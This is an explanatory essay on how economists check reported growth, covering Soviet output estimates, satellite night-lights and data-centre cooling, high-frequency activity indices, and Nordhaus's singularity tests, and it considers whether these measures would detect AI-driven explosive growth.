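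The Soviet office's comparisons with the United States are also hard to reconcile with its growth figures. *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov, 1999) reports that the office put Soviet output at 58% of the American level in 1960 and 64% in 1987. Between those years, official Soviet output rose about fourfold and American output about 2.5-fold, so the ratio should have reached over 90%. Different price weights could explain part of the discrepancy, but it is very large.

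Estimates of Soviet output per person varied even more than estimates of Soviet growth. Harrison lists figures for the 1980s from 12% to 57% of the American level. Researchers made different allowances for poor quality, narrow choice and empty shops. Nobody could settle the disagreement with production data, because a record of how many shoes a factory made doesn't show whether anyone could wear them.

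### The Gerschenkron effect

Measured growth also depends on which year's prices statisticians use, even if nobody cheats. In the 1950s, the economist Alexander Gerschenkron calculated that American machinery output grew 15-fold from 1899 to 1939 at 1899 prices, or 7.1% a year. At 1939 prices, it only doubled, or 1.7% a year.

Early prices give a large weight to products that later become cheap and plentiful, as with the computers that made the American economy appear to grow 37% in 1998. Economists now call this the Gerschenkron effect. The Fisher index would put American machinery growth at about 4.4% a year, but Gerschenkron thought averaging such different results would only hide the problem.

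Soviet statisticians valued output at "unchanged prices of 1926/27" for more than two decades, while the country went from making few machines to making many. Official figures put industrial growth at 7.2% a year from 1913 to 1950, compared with the CIA's estimate of 3.7%. Dikhanov is surprised that the gap isn't larger, since using old prices can by itself create one this size.

*Prices, Planners, and Producers* reports that officials invented most of the 1926/27 prices later, because the products had not been on sale in that year. This gave firms a chance to obtain high prices for new products, so disguised inflation could add to the Gerschenkron effect. A single physical series avoids both problems, but adding up different goods, such as tractors and steel, brings them back.

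### More machines, less growth

The slowdown after 1960 appears in all three growth estimates. The Soviet government kept investing heavily throughout, so an observer who tracked only the capital stock would have thought the economy was still expanding fast.

Easterly and Fischer (1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world once they controlled for investment and education. They attributed the slowdown to falling returns on capital. Other countries, such as Japan, had also increased their capital faster than their output, but Soviet industry seemed unusually bad at replacing workers with machines, which economists call a low elasticity of substitution.

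Suppose capital and labor start out equally important and the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of capital times labor. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is 2 / (1/capital + 1/labor):

| Capital | Output, elasticity of 1 | Output, elasticity of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 1.78 |

With the higher elasticity, every doubling of capital raises output by 41%. With the lower one, the first three doublings raise output by 33%, 20% and 11%, and it can never reach 2 no matter how many machines the country builds.

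Some economists dispute this explanation. Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in Easterly and Fischer's statistical work and reported that correcting it substantially changed the results. Harrison thinks a low elasticity fits the growth figures but implies implausible returns on capital in earlier decades. Allen, in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, rejects falling returns altogether and blames disastrous investment decisions and the diversion of researchers to military work.

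If Soviet growth slowed because machines couldn't replace workers, full automation would remove the constraint. If it slowed because officials put capital in the wrong places, robots could also build useless factories, and counts of machines and steel would rise whether or not the factories were useful.

### Watching without rewarding

Satellite monitoring of Soviet steelworks in 1985 would have confirmed that they were producing enormous quantities. It could also have exposed false reports, since no manager's bonus depended on the satellite readings and nobody would have had a reason to distort them. But the readings would have included sheet that was too thick along with sheet that customers needed. Independent observers who set no targets add no distortions of their own. They still can't tell from tonnage whether a product is useful, and the output they measure will reflect any targets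 the government sets.

Some technology companies have recently had a similar problem with AI tokens. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard that an employee built to rank colleagues by their token use, which exceeded 60 trillion in 30 days. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. Amazon's staff reportedly ran trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told them that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway. These cases don't show how much of the worldwide growth in token use is waste, and companies that pay for tokens have good reason to limit waste. In October 2026 Amazon issued guidelines telling engineers that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more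 value (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*).

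## Checking reported output from satellites

Since about 2010, economists have checked official growth figures against satellite images, mostly by measuring how bright countries are at night. This is useful because a government can publish a false figure more easily than it can change how its territory looks from orbit. More recently, analysts have begun to use satellite images to estimate the power of data centres from the cooling equipment outside them.

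### What the sensors record

The longest record of night-time lights comes from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), a series of weather satellites that the US Air Force used to photograph moonlit clouds. The pictures also showed city lights. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) explains how government scientists turned these pictures into data. The scientists discarded nights with clouds, bright moonlight, auroras or forest fires, and averaged the rest, about 39 nights a year. The data start in 1992 and give the brightness of each patch of land, just under a square kilometre in size, as a whole number from 0 to 63.

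Recorded brightness stops at 63, a ceiling reached by only 0.1% of patches worldwide but 1.6% in the Netherlands. The Air Force also changed the sensors' sensitivity without recording the settings, so a town could seem to brighten from one year to the next when nothing had changed on the ground. Blurring in the images also spreads a city's light over the surrounding countryside.

VIIRS, a newer sensor than DMSP, has been in orbit since late 2011. According to *OpenHamoye* (2026), a mapping project for Nigeria, VIIRS resolves details of 500 metres, compared with 2.7 kilometres for DMSP, and its better calibration lets researchers detect dim rural lighting. John Gibson, an economist at the University of Waikato, found that VIIRS data predicted GDP 80% better than DMSP data across almost 300 European regions.

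NASA's Black Marble product, based on VIIRS, provides daily readings. The World Bank's *Monitoring Economies Through Space* explains that its quality flags separate lasting lights from temporary ones such as wildfires and fishing fleets. Users can fill gaps caused by clouds with a reading from an earlier date, but in a cloudy region the filled-in series would lag behind a sudden change.

### From light to growth

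Let *y* be a country's true GDP growth, *z* its official growth and *x* the growth of its lights, all in logs. Henderson and colleagues assume that

*z* = *y* + error in the official figure

*x* = *βy* + error in the lights

where *β* is the percentage by which lights grow when true GDP grows 1%. The error in the lights includes differences in what countries make, since extra steel production adds more visible light than extra software. The two errors should be unrelated, because a statistician's mistakes don't affect a satellite.

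Nobody can observe *y*, so Henderson and colleagues compared *x* with *z*. Across 188 countries from 1992 to 2008, a 1% rise in lights went with a rise of about 0.3% in official GDP. Random errors in measured lights lower the 0.3 figure, so it does not mean that lights grow three times as fast as the economy. The estimate of *β* is about 1.15, so lights grow roughly in line with true output in the long run.

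They then combined the two measures:

best estimate = *λz* + (1 − *λ*) × growth predicted from lights

The weight *λ* minimizes the expected squared error. Calculating it requires an assumption about how much of the variation in official growth is real in countries with fairly good statistics. The table shows how much the result depends on that assumption. "Weak statistics" refers to 30 low- and middle-income countries that the World Bank rated 3 or less out of 10, and "better statistics" to 83 others.

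| Assumed real share of variation, better statistics | Weight on official growth, better statistics | Weight on official growth, weak statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.26 |

Henderson and colleagues chose the 90% row. Myanmar reported growth of 10.0% a year between 1992/93 and 2005/06, while its lights predicted 3.3%. The best estimate is therefore

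(0.48 × 10.0%) + (0.52 × 3.3%) = 6.5%

The same method raises the estimate of Burundi's growth from −0.7% to 1.1%. Both corrections are believable, because Burundi had a civil war for much of the period and Myanmar's rulers had reasons to exaggerate growth.

This formula would work badly in a growth explosion. Converted to yearly rates, it predicts GDP growth of about 2.8% plus a third of the growth in lights. If true growth were 30%, a *β* of 1.15 implies that lights would grow 35%, and the formula would predict GDP growth of only about 14%. Combining that with an accurate official figure of 30% would give 21%. The formula treats most unusual growth in lights as error, which is sensible when true growth rates differ by a few percentage points. But the errors in these long-run figures were typically under 3 percentage points a year, so 35% growth in lights for several years would be strong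 evidence of a real change. Dividing the growth in lights by *β* would then give a better estimate.

### Where lights add little

Xi Chen and William Nordhaus studied the same question in 2011 and gave lights less weight than Henderson and colleagues did. Chen and Nordhaus concluded that DMSP lights were likely to improve output estimates only for countries with the worst statistical systems, which had under 9% of the world's people. They also found lights unreliable in places with little output per square kilometre. Both studies give lights little or no weight for a country with good statistics. An AI-driven explosion would probably start in such a country, because most AI chips are in the United States.

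Lights also overlap heavily with electricity data. In the countries and years for which Henderson and colleagues had both, electricity use predicted GDP about as well as lights did, and with the same elasticity of 0.28. They had electricity data for only 61% of their observations, so the main advantage of lights is coverage, particularly of districts and cities. Where good electricity figures are already available, rising lights aren't separate evidence of growth.

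Lights also fit GDP less closely than readers often assume. In the 2012 study, lights on their own explain about 21% of the variation in GDP within countries. The main regression explains 77%, but much of that comes from changes common to all countries in a given year. *OpenHamoye* still cites the study for a figure above 70%.

### Do autocracies exaggerate?

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite data on night-time lights to look for false reporting of GDP. If a 10% rise in lights goes with a 3% rise in reported GDP in democracies but a 4% rise in otherwise similar autocracies, the autocracies may be inflating their figures. Martinez tested this with DMSP data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, using an index of political freedom to measure how autocratic each one was. He concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth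 by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, which has the same title, gives the example of a government reporting true growth of 2% as 2.7%.

The result depends on lights responding to true growth in the same way under both kinds of government, which they might not. Henderson and colleagues found signs that a given rise in lights goes with less GDP growth in high-income countries, most of which are democracies, though the difference was not statistically significant. Martinez replies that the gap between autocracies and democracies remains after controlling for level of development, economic structure, urbanisation and electrification.

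Martinez's better reply is that the gap is larger when governments have more reason to exaggerate. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), an earlier version of the study, it is larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid. A lasting difference in how people use light wouldn't change with the timing of elections. *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, an earlier study that also compared reported growth with lights, likewise argues that authoritarian governments overstate their growth.

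The 35% overstatement is an average, so it does not show that any particular government has lied. It is also too small to make ordinary growth look explosive, since an autocracy whose economy grew 3% would report about 4%. If the same proportion held at much higher rates, which nobody has tested, reported growth of 30% would correspond to true growth of about 22%.

### Why lights can miss growth

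*Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) gives an example of growth that satellites would miss. High grain prices make farmers in Iowa richer, and they eat out more often. The local diner stays open until 9 pm and puts fluorescent lights over some outdoor tables. VIIRS passes over at about 1:30 am, after the diner has closed, and the new lights would be too weak to detect anyway. In one experiment with the older DMSP satellites, researchers lit dark wilderness with a bank of 1,000-watt lamps and reflectors, and the satellites detected them on only half the nights. But if the farmers buy winter homes in Arizona, the lights at the building sites and on the new streets there stay on all night, including when VIIRS passes over.

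Satellites are better at detecting newly lit land than brighter lighting in places already lit. In data for 3,109 American counties from 2012 to 2019, Gibson and colleagues found that a 1% increase in lit area was associated with 0.27% more GDP, while a 1% increase in the average brightness of lit areas was associated with only 0.03% more. Farming rarely lights up new land, and its output is only about a tenth as strongly related to lights as urban output is.

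In the United States, total light has been falling while GDP grows, and LED lamps are a likely reason. LED street lamps can direct light at the street more precisely, so less escapes upwards. White LEDs also emit a good deal of blue light, which VIIRS barely registers. A city that replaces its street lamps with LEDs can therefore look darker from space even if its residents see just as well.

Lights also track differences in GDP between places much better than changes in GDP over time, and only the changes help in judging whether growth has sped up. In three studies of American and Chinese counties, states and provinces, a place with 1% more light than another had roughly 1% more GDP, but when light in one place rose by 1%, its GDP usually rose by less than 0.1%.

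Elasticities also differ between countries, between cities and rural areas, and between small and large regions, yet researchers often use ones estimated elsewhere. After India withdrew most of its banknotes in 2016, one study found that the affected districts became 12% darker. The study multiplied this by Henderson and colleagues' elasticity of 0.3 to estimate that output had fallen 3.6%. But that elasticity came from yearly national data and an older sensor, whereas the study used quarterly district data. With an elasticity of 0.1, the estimated loss would have been 1.2%.

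In a comment on the 2012 study, Berliant and Weiss (2013) object that its model leaves out prices. People use more light when electricity or lamps get cheaper, even if their incomes haven't changed. This omission would matter a great deal if an AI boom made energy much cheaper, because light use could then grow faster than the rest of the economy.

Recent work has fixed some of the technical faults. In *Illuminating the Global South*, Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) joined the DMSP and VIIRS records into one series for 1992–2023, corrected for the ceiling, the blurring and the change of satellites. They found that it predicts local development in poor countries better than the uncorrected data. Correcting the images still can't reveal growth that produced no extra light. Researchers also haven't agreed on what to measure. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) lists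 more than a dozen earlier studies, which variously use total light, light per area, average light and the inequality of light between places.

### Buildings, heat and ships

Daytime images show construction directly. The European Space Agency's WorldCover map classifies land in 10-metre squares. A 200-by-200-metre factory would cover 400 of these squares, but less than a fifth of one 500-metre VIIRS patch. *Economic Corridor Detection from Multi-Source Earth Observation and Commercial Geospatial Data* (2026) uses WorldCover to measure how built-up each part of Nigeria is, and leaves the growth of built-up areas for later work. A single map can't show a change of pace, so detecting explosive growth would require maps from several dates, all made the same way.

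Infrared sensors can detect blast furnaces, cement kilns and other very hot sources. Analysts can estimate a source's temperature by comparing several wavelengths, which lets them tell a furnace from a street lamp. It also helps them identify gas flares, which oil producers use to burn off unwanted gas. Flares produce about 3% of the light from the world's land but 31% of the light from sub-Saharan Africa, where they could easily be mistaken for prosperous towns. Analysts can tell from a hot furnace that a steelworks is running, but not how much usable steel it makes.

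Satellites pick up the radio signals that large ships use to report their position, and can use radar to find ships that have turned off their transmitters. These data track trade more closely than they track production. If automated factories mainly supplied their own country, shipping data would reflect little of their growth.

### Estimating a data centre's power from its cooling

Data centres are unusually easy to measure from above because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which are frequent but not very sharp, to see when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Sharper images then show the type of cooling, the number of cooling units and the number of fans on each. A model converts these details into the power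 the computers inside could draw, and Epoch AI checks the result against permits and other documents.

Suppose a site has 100 cooling units and each can remove 2 megawatts of heat, so the site can cool 200 megawatts of equipment. Counting the units is easy, but if each removes only 1.5 megawatts, or if a quarter of them are spares, the true figure is 150. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the margins of error as "surprisingly narrow". The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so outsiders may find it hard to test Epoch AI's claim.

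Even a rough estimate from satellite images can expose a large exaggeration. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, was the first one-gigawatt cluster for training AI models. Satellite images suggested that it had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The cooling estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly three to explain the difference.

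Estimating computing capacity takes another step, because analysts can't see which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, and projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds, while computing capacity would grow 4.5-fold. New cooling equipment would confirm the increase in power, but the increase in computing capacity depends on Google installing the chips that Epoch AI expects.

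Images of building sites also give early warning. The large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). A halt in land clearing would therefore be visible well before the supply of computing slowed.

### Would an automated economy be bright?

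A heavily automated economy would probably not look very bright to satellites at night. Outdoor lighting exists mostly so that people can see, and a factory without workers needs little of it. Some manufacturers already run production lines in the dark for this reason. Building the factories would produce light while people worked on the sites at night, and richer consumers might light up new suburbs. But if machines did the building too, and most of their output went into more machines, total output could grow far faster than night-time light.

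Suppose an economy grows 30% while its lights stay the same, and the government reports that growth accurately. Combining the reported figure with the growth predicted from lights, using the weights for countries with weak statistics, would still cut the estimate by about half. A comparison like Martinez's could also mislead. If autocracies automated their factories sooner than democracies did, their reported GDP would grow faster relative to their lights, just as it would if they were exaggerating it. In the United States, light is already falling while GDP rises, and nobody takes that as a sign that its GDP figures are false.

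Heat is harder to avoid. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, needs a plot larger than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A one-gigawatt site of that size would release about 300 watts per square metre, more than the 240 watts of sunlight that an average square metre of Earth absorbs. Thermal cameras would miss some of this heat because cooling systems carry much of it away in warm air and water vapour. Owners could also hide some by cooling with river or sea water. Ordinary factories spread less heat over more land, so they would be harder to single out than data centres or steelworks.

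If a government reported 30% growth but the country's lights at night hardly changed, analysts would next look for new roofs, power plants, furnaces and cooling equipment. An industrial explosion would need enormous numbers of all of these, and satellite images from a few successive years should show them. If the images showed little new construction, the government would have to explain how existing factories were producing so much more, or which services accounted for the growth.

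## Tracking activity with fast proxies

Satellite checks on growth usually compare images taken a year or more apart. To find out what an economy is doing this month, economists combine weekly or monthly figures, such as electricity output, rail freight and tax receipts. These fast proxies have tracked slumps and recoveries fairly well. They would be much less reliable in a growth explosion, because economists fit them to past business cycles.

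### When official figures stop

The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed the first estimate of third-quarter GDP and led the Bureau of Economic Analysis to plan two estimates instead of three (BEA, 2025). The second, in *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (BEA, 2026), put growth at an annual rate of 4.4% but came out 16 weeks after the quarter ended.

Mutikani (2025) reported in *Delayed US employment, CPI reports are due this week, with many gaps* that nobody surveyed households in October, which left the first gap ever in the US unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also issued no consumer price report for October. BLS says it carried rents forward from April, so its rent index showed no change in October. Gaps in price data make estimates of real GDP less accurate.

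Private data were still available, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago combined them with the public data it could get to estimate September's unemployment rate at 4.3%, according to The Standard's *With the US government dark alternate sources show a sluggish September*.

### The Li Keqiang index

In China, the main problem with official GDP figures is distrust. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party secretary and later prime minister, reportedly told an American diplomat that the figures were "for reference only". Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2019), in *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?*, recount that he preferred electricity consumption, rail cargo (which railways weigh because they charge by weight) and bank loans (which regulators oversee).

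After the conversation leaked, The Economist combined the three indicators into an index in 2010. The simplest version averages their growth rates, while CME Group's *China's Li Keqiang Index* gives 40% of the weight to loans, 40% to electricity and 20% to freight. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) estimates the best weights as 59%, 33% and 8%.

The choice matters a great deal when the three disagree. Suppose loans grow 14%, electricity grows 4% and freight falls 10%, roughly the pattern of 2015:

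| Loans / electricity / freight | Weighted average growth |
| --- | --- |
| Equal thirds | 2.7% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 5.2% |
| 59 / 33 / 8 | 8.8% |

These would give very different impressions of the same year, though none is an estimate of GDP growth until someone rescales it to match past GDP.

Critics also object that China uses less and less energy per unit of output. The Economist's *Qiang Ker-ching* (2023) replies that departures from a steady trend in electricity use still reveal booms and slumps, but this works only while the trend stays steady.

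### Extracting a common factor

Newer indices set the weights using principal components, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the series' combined variation as possible. This approach assumes that one hidden factor, the general state of the economy, moves all the series together, and that the rest of each series' movement is noise. The squares of the weights have to add up to one, since otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the sum's variation.

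A hypothetical index combines steel output, rail freight and electricity. In past data, steel and freight correlate at 0.8 with each other, while electricity correlates at only 0.2 with each of them.

Comparing each series with the same week a year earlier removes most seasonal swings. Subtracting the series' average growth from the result and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical size of its swings) keeps volatile series from dominating. With these correlations, the weights are 0.67 for steel, 0.67 for freight and 0.30 for electricity, which gets the least because it moves least with the others.

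| Series | Growth | Average growth | Standard deviation | Standardised growth | Times weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steel | 7% | 1% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Freight | 7% | 1% | 4% | 1.5 | 1.01 |
| Electricity | 3.5% | 0.5% | 3% | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The index is the sum of the last column, 1.98. To convert it into familiar units, economists regress past GDP growth on past values of the index. If that gives

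GDP growth = 2% + 0.8 × index

the reading corresponds to GDP growth of 3.6%.

The US Weekly Economic Index applies this method to ten series. *Measuring Real Activity Using a Weekly Economic Index* (Lewis, Mertens and colleagues, 2020) gives the original weights. The last column shows each group's share of the total, ignoring minus signs.

| Group | Series and weights | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
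| Labor market | Continuing jobless claims −0.41, temporary staffing 0.40, new jobless claims −0.37, taxes withheld from pay 0.30 | 49% |
| Industry | Steel 0.36, rail traffic 0.34, fuel sales 0.22, electricity 0.12 | 34% |
| Consumers | Retail sales 0.28, consumer confidence 0.23 | 17% |

The common factor explains just over half of the variation in the ten series. The index depends partly on government data. The two jobless claims series carry about a quarter of the weight, and the weekly claims report was also late during the 2025 shutdown.

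The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's China Cyclical Activity Tracker, or China CAT, uses eight series: electricity, exports, industrial production, consumer expectations, investment, construction, retail sales and rail freight. Chinese officials produce all eight, so Fernald and colleagues checked them against China's imports as recorded by the exporting countries. Imports and GDP move closely together in countries with good statistics. Their correlation is above 0.9 in the United States, but it was about 0.6 in China.

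Fernald and colleagues then tried all 16,383 combinations of 14 indicators, including GDP, and picked the eight indicators that together best matched these imports, both in the years used for fitting and in later ones. Adding official GDP made very little difference. They removed the long-run trend from each series before combining them, so the tracker measures how far growth is from its trend.

### How the indices performed in 2020

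The pandemic severely tested the Weekly Economic Index, which fell from 1.6% at the end of February 2020 to −11.5% in late April. Sixteen days after the second quarter ended, the index implied that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 33.1% that quarter. The first official estimate, published two weeks later, was 32.9%.

Such accuracy was unusual. From 2010 to 2019, the same method's typical error for annualised quarterly growth was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for the first official estimate. The published version of the study (Lewis, Mertens and colleagues, 2022) also reports weaker performance in the second half of 2020. The index jumped in April 2021, mostly because the baseline was the lockdowns of a year earlier (Dallas Fed, *About the WEI*).

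In China, official GDP in the first quarter of 2020 was 6.8% lower than a year earlier. *Verifying China's COVID-19 Recovery Using the FRBSF China CAT* (Beauregard, Fernald and Spiegel, 2020) converted this to 6.4 standard deviations below trend, compared with 4.0 for the China CAT, an activity tracker. By the third quarter, both measures were within about 0.1 standard deviations of trend. The tracker therefore supported the official account of a fast recovery, and suggested a milder slump than the GDP figures did.

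The Li Keqiang index, which combines electricity use, rail freight and loans, missed much of the economic damage from the pandemic because retail sales, air travel and the property market fell much further than industry, electricity use and rail freight.

### Is Chinese growth overstated?

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examines whether China's national statistics office corrects enough for exaggerated local GDP figures. Local officials have an incentive to exaggerate because their superiors reward them for meeting growth targets. Since the mid-2000s, provincial GDP figures have added up to about 5% more than the national total because the office adjusts for this exaggeration.

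Chen and colleagues tested this with data on value-added tax. If the statistics office shows an industry's tax payments growing 10% but the tax authority's receipts grow only 7%, the industry's output has probably grown more slowly than reported. The two sets of figures roughly matched until 2007–08 and then diverged. Chen and colleagues concluded that growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate, which would make the 2016 economy about a tenth smaller than reported.

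A second test used a model fitted to provincial data from before 2008 to predict later GDP from night-time lights, tax revenue, electricity, rail freight and trade. It also indicated that GDP was exaggerated after 2008. But the model assumes that each unit of GDP still needs as much electricity and freight as before, so a shift towards services could look like false reporting. The tax comparison is better evidence, though it could mislead if tax collection became less thorough.

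Clark and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by using lights to judge the other proxies. If errors in the satellite data are unrelated to errors in the official statistics, a proxy that predicts lights well should also predict true output well. They derived the 59/33/8 weights by comparing lights with loans, electricity and freight across Chinese provinces from 2004 to 2013. For the end of 2015, when many investors feared a crash, these weights implied growth of 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 7.1% to 9.2%, compared with the official figure of 6.6%.

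That result depends heavily on bank loans, which kept growing in 2015. Fernald and colleagues object that the Chinese government expands lending to fight slowdowns, so rapid loan growth can accompany a weak economy. Clark and colleagues also scaled their prediction to official GDP growth up to 2012. If officials had overstated growth by two percentage points each year, the prediction would be two points too high as well. Their study is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2015, but poor evidence that the official growth rate was right.

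*Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compares China's official growth with a factor-based indicator. The indicator fell by five points between early 2014 and early 2015 while official growth hardly moved, which suggests that officials were smoothing the figures. The two have matched closely since 2020, at around 5% in late 2024, and the paper concludes that recent figures are not overstated. But the indicator takes its long-run trend from official GDP, so it could miss a steady exaggeration.

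Estimates for 2025 are far apart:

| Source | Chinese growth in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Official | 5.0% |
| Bank of Finland | about 4% |
| Rhodium Group | 2.5–3% |

The Bank of Finland's estimate appears in Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026). Rhodium Group, a research firm, attributes the weak growth to a collapse in fixed-asset investment, according to The Standard's *China economy grew below 3 pc in 2025*. In *China's Economy* (2025), Rhodium estimates growth late in the year at only about 1% and doubts it will reach even 2% in 2026 without stronger domestic demand. The China CAT can't show the actual growth rate, because it measures growth relative to trend. The San Francisco Fed's *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker* (2026) gives a reading of 0.15 standard deviations from trend for the third quarter of 2025, which is compatible with a trend of either 5% or 3%.

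An exaggeration of one or two percentage points seems plausible to me, mainly because of the tax evidence. The dispute matters a lot for China's economic policy, but even the official figure is far below 30%.

### Why explosive growth would break the fit

If steel, freight and electricity in the invented index all grew 30%, their standardised growth would be 4.8, 7.3 and 9.8, and the formula would give GDP growth of only about 11%. Steel and freight swing much more than GDP in ordinary business cycles, so the formula converts a large rise in them into a much smaller rise in GDP. Satellite lights would understate explosive growth for a similar reason.

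Removing trends can also hide a lasting rise in growth. Fernald and colleagues use a fairly flexible trend, which adapts to changes over a few years. If Chinese growth rose to 30% and stayed there, their tracker would jump at first, then drift back towards zero, its reading for a normal year, as the trend caught up.

Electricity use becomes a less reliable proxy when the structure of the economy changes. Suppose new data centres raise electricity growth in the example from 3.5% to 9.5%, while steel and freight grow as before. The factor index would then imply GDP growth of 4.1% instead of 3.6%, and a Li Keqiang index with equal weights would rise by two points. Both would rise as if factory activity had grown along with electricity use, as it used to. Data centres also produce something of value, but the old relationship between electricity and output cannot be used to estimate how much.

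Updating the weights wouldn't necessarily help. If electricity use came to depend mostly on data centres and its correlation with steel and freight dropped to zero, principal component analysis would give it a weight of zero. The index would then leave out the one series that reflected the new industry.

Automation could cause even larger errors in the Weekly Economic Index, because almost half of its weight is on the labor market. Imagine that AI replaces workers while production and sales boom. If the four labor series were each two standard deviations worse than usual and the other six two standard deviations better, the original weights would give

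(2 × 1.55) − (2 × 1.48) = 0.14

which is almost exactly an average week.

### How an observer could notice

The simplest check is to look at each series separately. In the last example, the index would be near average while most of its components were far from it, which is a reason to distrust the index. For electricity, an observer can also separate data centres from other users. American electricity use grew 2% in 2025, but it would have grown only about 1% without data centres.

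The Dallas Fed re-estimates the weights in the Weekly Economic Index every January and July and publishes the old weights alongside the new. A sharp fall in electricity's weight would also suggest that electricity no longer moves with the rest of the economy.

An observer can also watch for errors that persist in one direction. In late November 2026 the index averaged 3.13% over 13 weeks, compared with GDP growth of 2.29% over the four quarters to the third quarter, according to the Dallas Fed's *Weekly Economic Index* (2026). The corresponding figures were 2.50% and 2.03% in March, and 2.79% and 2.10% in August. The index was higher each time, and the gap widened. But its averages cover more recent weeks than the GDP figures do, and in 2018 it was too low by as much as a full percentage point, so a gap of this size does not indicate a break.

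Formal tests take longer. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015), in *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, measured how well their indices explained Chinese imports in successive 20-quarter windows and found a break in early 2008, after which the fit improved. When they repeated the tests with more data for the 2019 study, they found no break. A 20-quarter window takes five years to fill with new data, too slow to be much help during explosive growth.

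## Combining the indicators into a verdict

Every indicator can mislead, so a judgement about explosive growth has to draw on several and needs rules for cases where they conflict. The economist William Nordhaus drew up one set of tests, and researchers at Stanford University have turned part of it into a scoreboard they update monthly.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked for signs that information technology was about to make American growth accelerate sharply. In a 2017 manuscript of the paper, he defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

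His tests come from a growth model in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor decides the outcome. Suppose the two start out equally important, and capital then grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Capital's share of income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times as high | 1% |
| 1 | 10 times as high | 50% |
| 2 | 30 times as high | 91% |

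With an elasticity above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%. Growth then keeps speeding up, because ever-better machines produce more machines. In Nordhaus's simulation, which has an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves 10% a year, growth passes 20% when capital's share passes 80%.

| Test | Result for the United States |
| --- | --- |
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous; close to 1 |
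| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative; growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising capital share | Positive, but about a century from the singularity |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative; the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive, but over a century away |
| Productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but the dates he projected are the weakest part of his argument. Capital's share had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and he calculated that at this rate it would reach 80% in about 2100. Projecting a constant rate assumes that the acceleration he was testing for will not happen, and Nordhaus himself called such projections primitive. His tests are better evidence that the singularity had not begun than that it was a century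 away.

### Stanford's tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched the Takeoff Tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker. It follows 12 American indicators and keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains why the researchers dropped the others. Timely estimates of the elasticity are hard to produce, and nobody regularly publishes figures for productivity growth that the national accounts miss. The ratio of capital to output could rise or fall during explosive growth.

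The newest reading available is from 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of explosive growth | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of output per hour and of total factor productivity; network-adjusted capital share of electronics, and the highest such share in any industry; primary energy use |

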